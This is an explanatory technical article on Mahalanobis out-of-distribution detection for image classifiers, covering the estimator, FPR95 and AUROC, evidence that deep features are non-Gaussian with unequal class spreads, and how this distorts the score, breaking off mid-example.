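# Non-Gaussian deep features and corrections for Mahalanobis out-of-distribution scoring

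## How the Mahalanobis score works and what it assumes

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID). A Mahalanobis detector fits a Gaussian, the multivariate bell curve, to a neural network's internal activations for each class of training images, then measures how far a new image's activations lie from the nearest class. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the detector, which works on an already trained classifier without changing it. It is still a common baseline, and recent proposals such as *MahaVar* (2026) start from the same fit. Its results vary a great deal between networks, and much of the variation seems to come from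 how closely the activations match the Gaussians that the method assumes.

A classifier needs a separate signal of this sort because its output has no entry for "none of these". The last step of a standard classifier, the softmax, turns one score per class into probabilities that add up to one. A network with only the classes cat and dog therefore divides all its probability between them even when the picture shows a truck, and it may well put 99% on one of them. Lee and colleagues observe in their conference slides that a classifier's answer is meaningful only when the input reasonably resembles the training samples. How a system should handle a rejected input depends on the application. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, mention asking a human, steering towards a safe state, or declining to predict.

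Benchmarks usually decide whether an image is out-of-distribution by its label rather than its appearance. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution (ID) if the classifier has a dog class.

### The estimator

A neural network transforms an image layer by layer. The activations of the penultimate layer form the feature vector $z$, which has $d$ coordinates. The final layer is linear and gives class $c$ the score $w_c^\top z + b_c$, where $w_c$ is a weight vector and $b_c$ is a bias. The dimension $d$ is large. For example, it is 1,024 for SwinV2-B, one of the image models that Müller and Hein (2025) examine in *Mahalanobis++*.

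Fitting the detector takes one pass over the $N$ training images. For each class $c$, with $N_c$ images, one averages the feature vectors to get the class mean:

$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i .$$

One then subtracts from every feature vector the mean of its own class and computes a single covariance matrix from all the residuals together:

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\hat\mu_c)(z_i-\hat\mu_c)^\top .$$

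The diagonal entries of $\hat\Sigma$ are the variances of each coordinate, and the other entries describe how pairs of coordinates vary together. This shared covariance, which many papers call "tied", is the average of the class covariances weighted by each class's share of the training set, so classes with more images have more influence on it.

For a new image with feature vector $z$, the Mahalanobis distance to class $c$ is

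$$D_c(z) = (z-\hat\mu_c)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z-\hat\mu_c).$$

Strictly, $D_c(z)$ is a squared distance, though the literature mostly omits "squared". The detector takes the smallest value over the classes, $D(z)=\min_c D_c(z)$, and rejects the image as OOD when $D(z)$ exceeds a threshold. A common choice is the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, which can be set without any OOD examples.

Lee and colleagues refined the score by shifting each input slightly to lower its distance and by combining distances from several layers, using weights from a logistic regression. According to Müller and Hein, the field has since moved to using only the penultimate layer.

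The sign of the score varies between papers. Lee and colleagues define a confidence score as the maximum over classes of $-D_c(z)$, which equals $-D(z)$. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) uses the same negative form. Zhang and colleagues write their general detection rule with a score that rises with "OOD-ness". A high score can therefore mean that an input is familiar or unfamiliar, depending on the paper, although in all of them a large distance means that it is unfamiliar.

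### Eigenvalues and a two-dimensional example

The inverse covariance in the formula rescales each direction by how much the training features vary along it. Every covariance matrix has $d$ perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the residuals are uncorrelated, and the variance along each one is the corresponding eigenvalue $\lambda_j$. If $l_j$ is the coordinate of $z-\hat\mu_c$ along eigenvector $j$, the distance becomes a plain sum, as Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, write it:

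$$D_c(z)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{l_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

If a class in $d=2$ dimensions has its mean at the origin and covariance matrix $\mathrm{diag}(4,\,0.25)$, the eigenvectors are the two axes, with eigenvalues 4 and 0.25 and standard deviations 2 and 0.5. The points $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are $2^2/4=1$ and $2^2/0.25=16$. The second is larger because the class varies less along the second axis, where a distance of 2 is four standard deviations, compared with one along the first axis.

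If the class is Gaussian, the probability that one of its members has a distance above $t$ is $e^{-t/2}$ in two dimensions. The 95% threshold is then about 5.99, so the detector accepts $(2,0)$ and rejects $(0,2)$. About 61% of class members have a larger distance than $(2,0)$, and about 0.03% have a larger distance than $(0,2)$. If another class has the same covariance and its mean at $(0,3)$, the point $(0,2)$ is at distance $1^2/0.25=4$ from that mean. The minimum over classes then drops from 16 to 4, and the detector accepts the point.

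The rescaling also helps in practice. With CIFAR-10 (small images in ten object classes) as the training set and Tiny ImageNet as the OOD set, Lee and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance separated the two better than Euclidean distance to the class means or the largest softmax probability. But an error in a small eigenvalue can change the score a lot, because the sum gives every direction equal weight after scaling by its standard deviation.

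### How researchers measure a detector

Papers in this area often report FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input has a larger distance than a random ID input. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, and random guessing gives 50%. For example, if the ID distances are 2, 5 and 9 and the OOD distances are 4 and 12, the OOD input has the larger distance in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 67%.

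The names come from treating ID inputs as the "positive" class, as Lee and colleagues and the first *OpenOOD* (2022) benchmark do. In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues make OOD the positive class. AUROC is the same under both conventions once the sign of the score is flipped, but FPR95 is not. Read literally, it becomes the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, so FPR95 figures from the two conventions are not interchangeable.

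In the original experiments on a ResNet, with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) as OOD, the plain distance had an FPR95 of about 45% and an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 68% and 89.9% for the largest softmax probability. Adding both refinements lowered the FPR95 to about 4%, partly because Lee and colleagues chose the settings with a validation set that included images from the same OOD source. When they tuned on artificially perturbed ID images instead, the FPR95 was about 24%.

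SVHN is far-OOD for a network trained on CIFAR-10 because its house numbers look nothing like CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training classes, as CIFAR-10 images do for a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has similar small photographs but a hundred different classes. In that near-OOD test, Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 74.9% for the plain Mahalanobis distance, below the 80.1% for the largest softmax probability. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports the same weakness on OpenOOD's near-OOD sets.

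Ren and colleagues' remedy is the relative Mahalanobis distance, $\min_c D_c(z)-D_0(z)$, where $D_0$ is the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all training features regardless of class. The subtraction is meant to remove the part of the distance that is unrelated to the classes.

Many comparisons in this field use the OpenOOD benchmark suite. Version 1.5 has four standard settings, with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K (1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes) and a 200-class subset of ImageNet as the ID data. For the CIFAR settings, Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD sets into near and far by content. ImageNet's classes are too varied for that, so they sorted its OOD sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. This makes "near-OOD" a somewhat circular label on ImageNet, though a useful one. The near group for ImageNet consists of SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 other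 categories of the larger ImageNet collection) and NINCO.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") because older test sets were contaminated with objects from ImageNet classes. In random samples of 400 images from each of the common test sets, they found such objects in 59.5% of the images from Places, 41.6% of those from SSB-hard and 25.6% of those from Textures. The benchmark counts a detector as wrong when it correctly accepts one of these images. Removing them lowered the FPR95 of both the Mahalanobis detector and the softmax baseline, with a larger drop for the Mahalanobis detector. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected all 5,879 images in NINCO's 64 classes. Results on NINCO deserve more trust than those on SSB-hard, where even a perfect detector would have a sizeable FPR95.

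### Why one might expect Gaussian features

Nothing in the training of a classifier mentions Gaussians. Lee and colleagues' reason for expecting them comes from linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that models each class as a Gaussian and gives all classes the same covariance $\Sigma$. Let $\pi_c$ be the frequency of class $c$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $c$ given $z$ is proportional to $\pi_c$ times the density of class $c$ at $z$, and the logarithm of that product is

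$$-\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z \;+\; \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z \;-\; \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c \;+\; \log\pi_c \;+\; \text{const}.$$

The first term is the same for every class, so normalising the probabilities cancels it. The rest is linear in $z$, and the class posterior is exactly a softmax with weights $w_c=\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ and biases $b_c=-\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\log\pi_c$. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance therefore lead to a softmax classifier. Lee and colleagues conclude that the features of a softmax classifier "might also follow" such a distribution.

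The "might" is necessary because a softmax posterior does not imply Gaussian features. If the density of class $c$ is proportional to $h(z)\exp(w_c^\top z)$, where $h(z)$ is any base density whose tails fall off fast enough, then $h(z)$ cancels just as the quadratic term did, and the posterior is again a softmax with weights $w_c$. Yet $h$ can be lopsided, have several humps, or have much heavier tails than a Gaussian. For two classes, statisticians call this the exponential tilt model, and *Semi-supervised Logistic Learning Based on Exponential Tilt Mixture Models* (2019) sets out its equivalence with logistic regression. The features can also be discrete. If a single feature is a count that follows a Poisson distribution with mean 2 in one class and mean 6 in the other, and the classes are equally frequent, the log-ratio of the two class probabilities at count $x$ is $x\log 3-4$, which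 is linear in $x$. *A Theoretical Analysis of Logistic Regression and Bayesian Classifiers* (2021) gives the general result for exponential families, which include the Gaussian and the Poisson.

The cancelled term, $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$, has no effect on the ratios between classes, which are all a classifier has to get right. A detector needs the term because it has to determine whether $z$ is likely under any class at all. The Mahalanobis distance therefore depends on a part of the distribution that the classifier's training objective leaves unconstrained. This fits with what Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) found in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, that the detector's strong performance came from information that is of no use for classification.

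The same point limits Lee and colleagues' experimental evidence. They assigned test images to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance and matched the softmax classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This is a good sign for the class means and the boundaries between classes, but it is weak evidence about the shape of each class's feature distribution, since many non-Gaussian shapes would give the same boundaries.

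### The two assumptions, and a requirement on the data

As Müller and Hein state explicitly, the probabilistic interpretation of the detector assumes that the feature vectors of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance matrix.

Under both assumptions, the log-density of class $c$ at $z$ is $-\tfrac12 D_c(z)$ plus a constant that is the same for every class, so the class with the smallest distance also has the highest density. The assumptions also imply that the distance from an ID input to its own class would have mean $d$ and variance $2d$. With $d=1024$, about 95% of ID inputs would have distances between roughly 930 and 1,115, and even a modestly unusual input would fall outside this narrow range.

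The assumptions can fail separately. Classes can be Gaussian but differ in spread. The constant in the log-density then varies by class, so the smallest distance no longer indicates the highest density. Classes can also share a covariance matrix but have heavy tails, meaning more extreme values than a Gaussian with the same variance would produce, which widens the narrow band of ID distances. Kamoi and Kobayashi call the shared covariance implausible, and Müller and Hein find that both assumptions fail badly in some widely used networks. The choice of network matters a great deal. On NINCO, Müller and Hein measured an FPR95 of 58.2% with SwinV2-B and 31.3% with another vision transformer, although SwinV2-B is the more accurate classifier.

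Even if the features are exactly Gaussian with one shared covariance, a training set with fewer images than feature dimensions produces a covariance matrix with some eigenvalues equal to zero. Such a matrix is singular, so it lacks the inverse that the distance formula needs. *Igeood* (2022) notes that this happens often with the Mahalanobis detector and that a pseudo-inverse, which ignores the directions with zero variance, then replaces the inverse. Scarce data is also a large part of why the classes share one covariance, which makes the shared matrix as much a numerical convenience as a belief about the features. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) justifies the single matrix by the small number of examples in a typical class.

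## How deep features depart from the Gaussian model

*Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) describes the Gaussian model of penultimate features as "empirically validated" and cites Lee and colleagues' classification results, which are weak evidence about the shape of the features. Müller and Hein examined the shape directly in ImageNet classifiers. Their main example is SwinV2-B, which reaches 87.1% accuracy. They compare it with DeiT3-B, another transformer, and with a vision transformer (ViT) trained with the augreg recipe.

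### Feature norms

Samples from a Gaussian in many dimensions nearly all have about the same length. To see why, let $z$ be Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and write it in coordinates along the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$. This rotation leaves the length unchanged and makes the coordinates independent. Coordinate $i$ equals $\mu_i+\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,g_i$, where $g_i$ is a standard Gaussian variable, so its square has mean $\lambda_i+\mu_i^2$ and variance $2\lambda_i^2+4\mu_i^2\lambda_i$. Summing over the coordinates gives

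$$\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2=\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)+\|\mu\|^2,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\|z\|^2)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(2\lambda_i^2+4\mu_i^2\lambda_i\right).$$

Müller and Hein use Chebyshev's inequality to show that the probability that $\|z\|^2$ differs from its mean by at least $\epsilon$ is at most its variance divided by $\epsilon^2$.

The squared norm of a vector with 1,024 independent standard normal coordinates has mean 1,024 and variance 2,048, so its standard deviation is about 45. The norm itself is about 32, with a standard deviation of about $45/(2\cdot 32)\approx 0.7$, or 2% of the norm. Roughly 95% of such vectors have norms between 30.6 and 33.4. In two dimensions, the norm averages 1.25 with a standard deviation of 0.66, a relative spread of about 50%.

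The example assumes equal eigenvalues, but those of real features are far from equal. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Kamoi and Kobayashi found that nine of the 512 directions accounted for about 70% of the variance. If a Gaussian vector had zero mean and equal variance in ten directions, with none in the rest, its norm would vary by more than 20%. A wide spread of norms is therefore evidence against the Gaussian model only if it exceeds the spread implied by the fitted means and covariance.

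Müller and Hein made that comparison by drawing samples for each ImageNet class from a Gaussian with the fitted class mean and the shared covariance, then comparing the samples' norms with those of the real training features. For SwinV2-B, the simulated norms stay close to their class average, while the observed norms have heavy tails and vary much more, both within classes and between class averages. They fitted the Gaussians to these same training features, so the mismatch cannot come from a difference between training and test images.

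Average norms that vary more across classes than in the simulation are a sign that the classes do not share a covariance. The formula for the mean squared norm holds for any distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, Gaussian or not, so if class $c$ has covariance $\Sigma_c$, its average squared norm differs between real and simulated features by exactly $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_c)-\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$. Müller and Hein plot norms rather than squared norms, so the correspondence is approximate. Heavy tails within a single class are more direct evidence against the Gaussian shape.

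Non-Gaussian features can also pass this check. For example, points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere all have the same norm.

### Tails along single directions

A quantile-quantile (QQ) plot compares a sample with a Gaussian one direction at a time. It shows the sorted values, divided by their standard deviation, against the values a standard Gaussian has at the same ranks. Gaussian data fall on the diagonal. With heavy tails, the curve bends above the diagonal at the right end and below it at the left.

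Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a common model of heavy tails, shows how far such tails can depart from the Gaussian. After rescaling to variance one, its 90th percentile is 1.14, slightly below the Gaussian's 1.28. Its 99.9th percentile is 4.56, against 3.09 for the Gaussian, and one sample in a million exceeds about 19, against 4.75. The distribution therefore looks almost normal near its centre and differs mainly in its rare values. The Mahalanobis distance squares these values, and a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs depends on the upper end of the resulting distances.

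Müller and Hein subtracted the class mean from each training feature and drew QQ plots along three directions. For SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B, the curves leave the diagonal, showing much heavier tails than a Gaussian. The augreg ViT's curves stay close to the diagonal.

The heavy tails in the plots could arise even if every class were Gaussian, although the paper takes them as evidence that individual classes are not. The plots pool the residuals of all thousand classes, and a pool of Gaussians with different variances has heavy tails because the widest classes supply most of the extreme values. Separating the two explanations requires dividing each residual by the standard deviation of its own class.

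Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, measured the tails of deep features in 36 pretrained vision, audio and language networks. They projected the class-centred features onto the directions of class means, standardised the projections within each class, and fitted the right tail with a density proportional to $(a^2+s^2)^{-\nu/2}$. A smaller $\nu$ means a heavier tail, and a Gaussian is the limit of infinite $\nu$. They report $\nu=4.1$ for a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k (the larger ImageNet collection). At that value, doubling the distance in the far tail lowers the density about 17-fold, whereas doubling it from four to eight standard deviations lowers a Gaussian density by a factor of more than ten billion.

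The tails were heavy in every network, but to very different degrees. The tail index $\nu$, which is lower for heavier tails, was 4.5 for the largest DINOv3 image model, 16.4 for the image encoder CLIP ViT-L/14, 7.9 for two audio models, and between 10 and 13 for the listed language models with 8 to 13 billion parameters. Tails also grew heavier with model size. From the smallest to the largest model, $\nu$ fell from 19.3 to 4.5 in the DINOv3 family and from 21.9 to 11.4 in the Qwen3 language models.

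This is good evidence that features have heavy tails within classes, and it comes from researchers who were not trying to improve an OOD detector. But it covers less than the detector uses. Avidan and colleagues looked only at the right tail, and only along directions that matter for classification, whereas Kamoi and Kobayashi traced much of the detector's success to the other directions.

### Differences in spread between classes

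Kamoi and Kobayashi object to the shared covariance on theoretical grounds, and they credit Ahuja and colleagues with raising the problem earlier. The class scores are inner products of the feature vector with the class weights, so the feature vector's direction largely decides the class. The features of each class can therefore stretch along a different ray from the origin.

Suppose two classes in two dimensions have means $(10,0)$ and $(0,10)$, and each has variance 4 along the direction of its mean and 0.25 perpendicular to it. Their covariances are $\mathrm{diag}(4,\,0.25)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.25,\,4)$, and the average is $2.125$ times the identity. The shared covariance therefore gives both classes circular contours, although their actual contours are narrow ellipses.

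Kamoi and Kobayashi illustrate the objection with a network for MNIST (images of handwritten digits) whose final features have two dimensions. The contours of the Mahalanobis distance visibly don't match the classes. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020) reached the same conclusion with four digits and a three-dimensional feature layer, and gave each class its own covariance. Both networks are much smaller than the ones people use, and in two or three dimensions classes can differ in few ways other than angle.

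Avidan and colleagues provide some support for this in high dimensions. In the largest DINOv3 model, for 93% of 1,000 classes, a class's features varied more along its own mean than along any other class's mean. Since the class means point in different directions, the covariances must differ too. These directions are measured from the average of all the data, because Avidan and colleagues first centred and rescaled every coordinate. The pattern was much weaker in the Qwen3 language models, where the spread along a class's own mean was at best about equal to the largest spread along another class's mean.

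Müller and Hein measured how much the covariances differ overall. For each class $c$ they computed

$$A=\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(\hat\Sigma_c-\hat\Sigma)\hat\Sigma^{-1/2},$$

where $\hat\Sigma_c$ is the covariance of that class and $\hat\Sigma$ is the shared one. Multiplying by $\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}$ on both sides rescales the space so that the shared variance is one in every direction. For a unit vector $u$, the number $u^\top A u$ is then the relative error of the shared variance along $u$. It is 0.5 if the class has 50% more variance there, and $-0.5$ if it has 50% less. The variance-deviation score is the average of the squared error over random directions, which has a closed form:

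$$\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[(u^\top A u)^2\right]=\frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(A^2)+\mathrm{tr}(A)^2}{d(d+2)}.$$

To derive it, we write $u$ in the eigenbasis of $A$, with eigenvalues $a_i$, so that $u^\top A u=\sum_i a_i u_i^2$. On the unit sphere, $\mathbb{E}[u_i^4]=3/(d(d+2))$ and, for $i\neq j$, $\mathbb{E}[u_i^2u_j^2]=1/(d(d+2))$. Squaring the sum and substituting these averages gives the formula. Müller and Hein then average over all classes.

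Before feature normalization, the score is 0.26 for SwinV2-B, 0.24 for DeiT3-B and 0.05 for the augreg ViT. If every class had the same covariance up to a factor $1+\delta$, then $A$ would be $\delta$ times the identity and the score would be $\delta^2$. The square root of the score therefore gives the typical error in a class's variance, which is about 51% for SwinV2-B, 49% for DeiT3-B and 22% for the augreg ViT. Sampling error explains very little of this, since Gaussian classes with identical covariances and roughly 1,200 training images each would score about 0.002. The augreg ViT therefore also breaks the second assumption, though less badly than the other two models.

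Differences in spread between classes can produce moderately heavy tails in the QQ plots but are unlikely to produce very heavy ones. If all classes were Gaussian and equally frequent, a score of 0.26 would raise the kurtosis of the pooled residuals (the average fourth power of the standardised values) from the Gaussian value of 3 to about 3.8, averaged over directions in the rescaled space. By comparison, Student's t with five degrees of freedom has a kurtosis of 9.

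When features have many dimensions, the score mostly measures whether a class is larger or smaller overall and largely misses differences in orientation. In the two-class example above, $A$ has eigenvalues of about $0.88$ and $-0.88$, and the score is 0.39. If the same mismatch occurred in two of 1,024 directions and the classes matched in the rest, the score would be about 0.000003. A class stretched along its own ray produces this kind of mismatch, so a low score does not refute Kamoi and Kobayashi's objection.

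Müller and Hein report the score for eleven networks. The table sets it beside the FPR95 of the plain Mahalanobis detector on NINCO.

| Network | Variance-deviation score | FPR95 on NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 0.05 | 31.3% |
| ViT-B/16, miil | 0.12 | 56.2% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg2 | 0.14 | 69.8% |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP pretraining | 0.17 | 57.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-21k | 0.17 | 48.7% |
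| EVA02-B | 0.21 | 31.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.22 | 64.6% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.22 | 58.9% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, ImageNet-21k | 0.23 | 30.3% |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 52.5% |
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 58.2% |

One of the best detectors has the lowest score, but the rest of the table shows little relationship between score and detection performance. For example, ConvNeXtV2-B with ImageNet-21k pretraining has one of the highest scores and the lowest FPR95. Unequal spread is a real departure from the Gaussian model, but by itself it poorly predicts how well the detector works.

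### The same architecture under different training

The augreg ViT is a useful comparison because other networks share its architecture. It is a ViT-B/16 that Steiner and colleagues trained with a carefully tuned combination of data augmentation and regularization, first on ImageNet-21k and then on ImageNet-1K. Müller and Hein plotted the feature norms of four ViT-B/16 networks trained with different recipes. In three of them, the norms varied strongly and were skewed in different directions. Only the augreg network had norms roughly as concentrated as a Gaussian would predict. The norms of the larger augreg ViT are similarly concentrated.

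The closest comparison is with augreg2, which has the same architecture as augreg and started from the same ImageNet-21k checkpoint. The two differ in their final training on ImageNet-1K, including its learning rate and augmentations. Augreg2 is slightly more accurate, at 85.1% against 84.5%, but its norms vary widely, its QQ plots have long tails, and its FPR95 on NINCO is more than twice as high. The final stage of training must therefore be enough to change the shape of the features.

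Müller and Hein leave the cause open. An earlier experiment offers a hint, although it measured detection and not the shape of the features. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024) compared 296 ViTs with varied training settings, and tested the Mahalanobis detector on simple synthetic images such as noise. Among the ViT-B/16 networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the FPR95 on these images was around 0% for most checkpoints when the final stage used a learning rate of 0.01, but never below 30% when it used 0.03, although classification accuracy could be just as high. Larger weight decay during pretraining also helped.

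They hypothesize that weight decay gives the feature space a favourable structure and that a small learning rate preserves it. One of their own results fits this poorly, because the pretrained checkpoints had an FPR95 of 40–90% on the same synthetic images before the final stage. That stage must therefore have created at least part of the structure, not just preserved it.

The supervised ViT-B/16 in Avidan and colleagues' comparison had a tail index of 4.1, among the heaviest tails they list, so ViT-B/16 features cannot be assumed to be Gaussian under most training.

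### Normality tests on other networks

Tests on convolutional networks have consistently found that Gaussian features are uncommon, but the results differ on where in the network the departure occurs. In *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian*, Chapman and Farvardin (2024) fitted five standard distributions to the activations of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 on four image datasets. The Gaussian fitted poorly after the first layer, and the best fits were the Weibull and gamma distributions, which allow only non-negative values and can have long right tails. Tails generally lengthened with depth, though on the two easier datasets they shortened again in the last layer.

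*Igeood* found nearly the opposite in the earlier layers of a DenseNet. It applied the Shapiro–Wilk test to each coordinate within each class. The average test statistic $W$, which equals 1 for a perfect fit, was close to 1 at every layer except the penultimate one, where the Gaussian assumption sometimes failed. The 2020 study with the four-digit network instead describes class-specific Gaussians as appropriate only at the penultimate layer.

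Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the tests treat classes. Chapman and Farvardin do not describe subtracting class means or separating the classes, and features pooled over classes would form a mixture with several peaks even if each class were exactly Gaussian. Their finding fairly describes raw activations, but the detector assumes that features are Gaussian within each class, not when pooled. The *Igeood* test is closer to this assumption, and it found the problem in the penultimate layer, which the detector now normally uses.

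The test can also reject normality when $W$ is near 1. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) applied the same test to the class scores of a network trained on MNIST. With 5,000 values per class, $W$ was between 0.983 and 0.998, but the test rejected normality for every class, with p-values below 0.00005. In an ordinary network, class scores are linear functions of the features. A linear function of a Gaussian vector is also Gaussian, so non-Gaussian scores would rule out Gaussian features.

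With large samples, a normality test almost always rejects the Gaussian model, because it can detect departures too small to matter. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) makes this criticism of Mardia's test, which checks the skewness and kurtosis of all coordinates together, and replaces it with two-dimensional t-SNE maps of the features overlaid with fitted ellipses. The criticism is sound, but the maps are a weak replacement because t-SNE distorts distances and cluster shapes. QQ plots and the variance-deviation score are more useful here because they show how large a departure is, not only whether it is statistically significant.

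### Coordinates with extreme values

In language models, a few coordinates can be much larger than the rest. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes coordinates hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, which occur at a single token position and hardly change between inputs. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports a largest activation of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30–40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model.

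These massive activations are distinct from outlier features, which are coordinates that are large for many tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) used a magnitude threshold to identify outlier features and found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which coincided with a massive activation.

Such a coordinate upsets the Gaussian fit according to how much it varies, not how large it is. Subtracting the class mean reduces a coordinate that always equals 1,000 to zero. Before that subtraction, however, the coordinate makes the norm check useless. Adding it to 1,024 standard normal coordinates raises the norm from 32 to about 1,000 and lowers the norm's standard deviation from 0.7 to 0.02, so the norms look tightly concentrated however the other coordinates are distributed. A large coordinate that varies between inputs can dominate the covariance. *Model Internal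 Sleuthing* reports middle layers in which one or two directions account for 50–90% of the variance.

A detector that uses the last layer may avoid the most extreme outliers. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that outliers in layer outputs diminish in the final layers. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found no massive activations in the last layer of the models it examined, though it found other outlier coordinates there. Outliers also depend on how the model is trained. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites Park and colleagues, who trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model without the usual outliers by changing the optimizer.

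### From single coordinates to the joint distribution

Most of these checks look at one coordinate or direction at a time, so they can refute the Gaussian model but not confirm it. *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (2021) points out that one non-Gaussian coordinate is enough to rule out a joint Gaussian, but a joint distribution can be non-Gaussian even when every coordinate is Gaussian. For example, let $x$ be a standard Gaussian variable and let $y$ equal $x$ or $-x$ depending on a fair coin toss. Both variables have perfect QQ plots and they are uncorrelated, but they are not jointly Gaussian because every point $(x,y)$ lies on one of two crossing lines. A distribution is jointly Gaussian only if its projection onto every direction is Gaussian. The three directions that Müller and Hein plotted are therefore enough to refute the model for SwinV2-B,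 but not to confirm it for the augreg ViT.

One remedy is to check the Mahalanobis distance itself, which combines all the coordinates. If a class is Gaussian, the distances of its members follow a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, and a QQ plot can compare the two. In the coin-toss example, the distance is $2x^2$, which has the correct mean of 2 but a variance of 8 instead of 4, so the plot would show the mismatch. *Gaussian Latent Representations for Uncertainty Estimation using Mahalanobis Distance in Deep Classifiers* (2023) used this plot on features of reduced dimension. Its training method more than halved the average gap to the chi-squared quantiles compared with a standard classifier. Features can pass this check without being Gaussian, since other distributions can produce the same distribution of distances.

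Chapman and Farvardin found that pairs of features in ResNet-18 were uncorrelated over their normal range but tended to take extreme values together. Plots of single coordinates could not reveal this joint departure from the Gaussian model. A covariance matrix cannot represent it either, because the matrix has one number per pair of coordinates for both ordinary and extreme values.

A simple model produces this pattern and the earlier ones. In it, an image's residual is $r\,g$, where $g$ has independent Gaussian coordinates and $r$ is a positive scale shared by all of them. If $r$ varies between images, the coordinates are uncorrelated but become extreme together, each has heavy tails, and the norms spread out. If $r$ varies only between classes, every class is Gaussian but the classes differ in spread. Müller and Hein's measurements on SwinV2-B are consistent with a mixture of the two cases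 but do not rule out other explanations.

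## How varying norms and spreads corrupt the score

A poor Gaussian fit matters only if it changes which inputs the detector accepts. Unequal spreads do this by making the shared covariance too wide for some classes and too narrow for others. Suppose two classes of equal size have variances 1 and 9 along some direction, so the shared variance is their average, 5. A point at distance 3 from its class mean in that direction scores $3^2/5=1.8$ in either class, even though it is three standard deviations out in the narrow class and only one in the wide class. With the correct variances, the scores would be 9 and 1.

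A single threshold then produces different error rates in the two classes. If this were the only direction and both classes were Gaussian with means far apart, the detector would have to accept everything within about 4.9 of a class mean to accept 95% of ID inputs. That distance is 1.6 standard deviations in the wide class, so the detector would reject about 10% of its members. It is 4.9 standard deviations in the narrow class, so the detector would reject almost no members and would also accept OOD inputs that lie well outside the class.

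Müller and Hein found a similar imbalance on ImageNet. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the ID test images, the rejected images came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so 5% of the images chosen at random would come from about 920 classes. Unequal spread may not explain the whole gap, since some classes probably contain more unusual images than others.

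Variation in length can distort the shared covariance even when all classes have the same overall size. In the earlier example with class means $(10,0)$ and $(0,10)$, each class stretches along its own mean, but the shared variance is 2.125 in every direction. A member of the first class at $(12,0)$ is one standard deviation longer than average and scores $4/2.125\approx1.9$. A point at $(10,1.5)$ is three standard deviations to the side but scores only $2.25/2.125\approx1.1$. The detector therefore gives a higher score to an ordinary change in length than to an extreme change in direction. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) describes the general problem, in which variation in norms can dominate the covariance fit and increase the overlap between ID and OOD scores.

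### How heavy tails raise the threshold

Heavy tails change both the covariance and the threshold. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect. Suppose that the residuals from the class means have independent Gaussian coordinates in $d$ dimensions, with standard deviation 1 for 90% of images and 3 for the other 10%. The pooled variance in each direction is

$$0.9\cdot 1+0.1\cdot 9=1.8.$$

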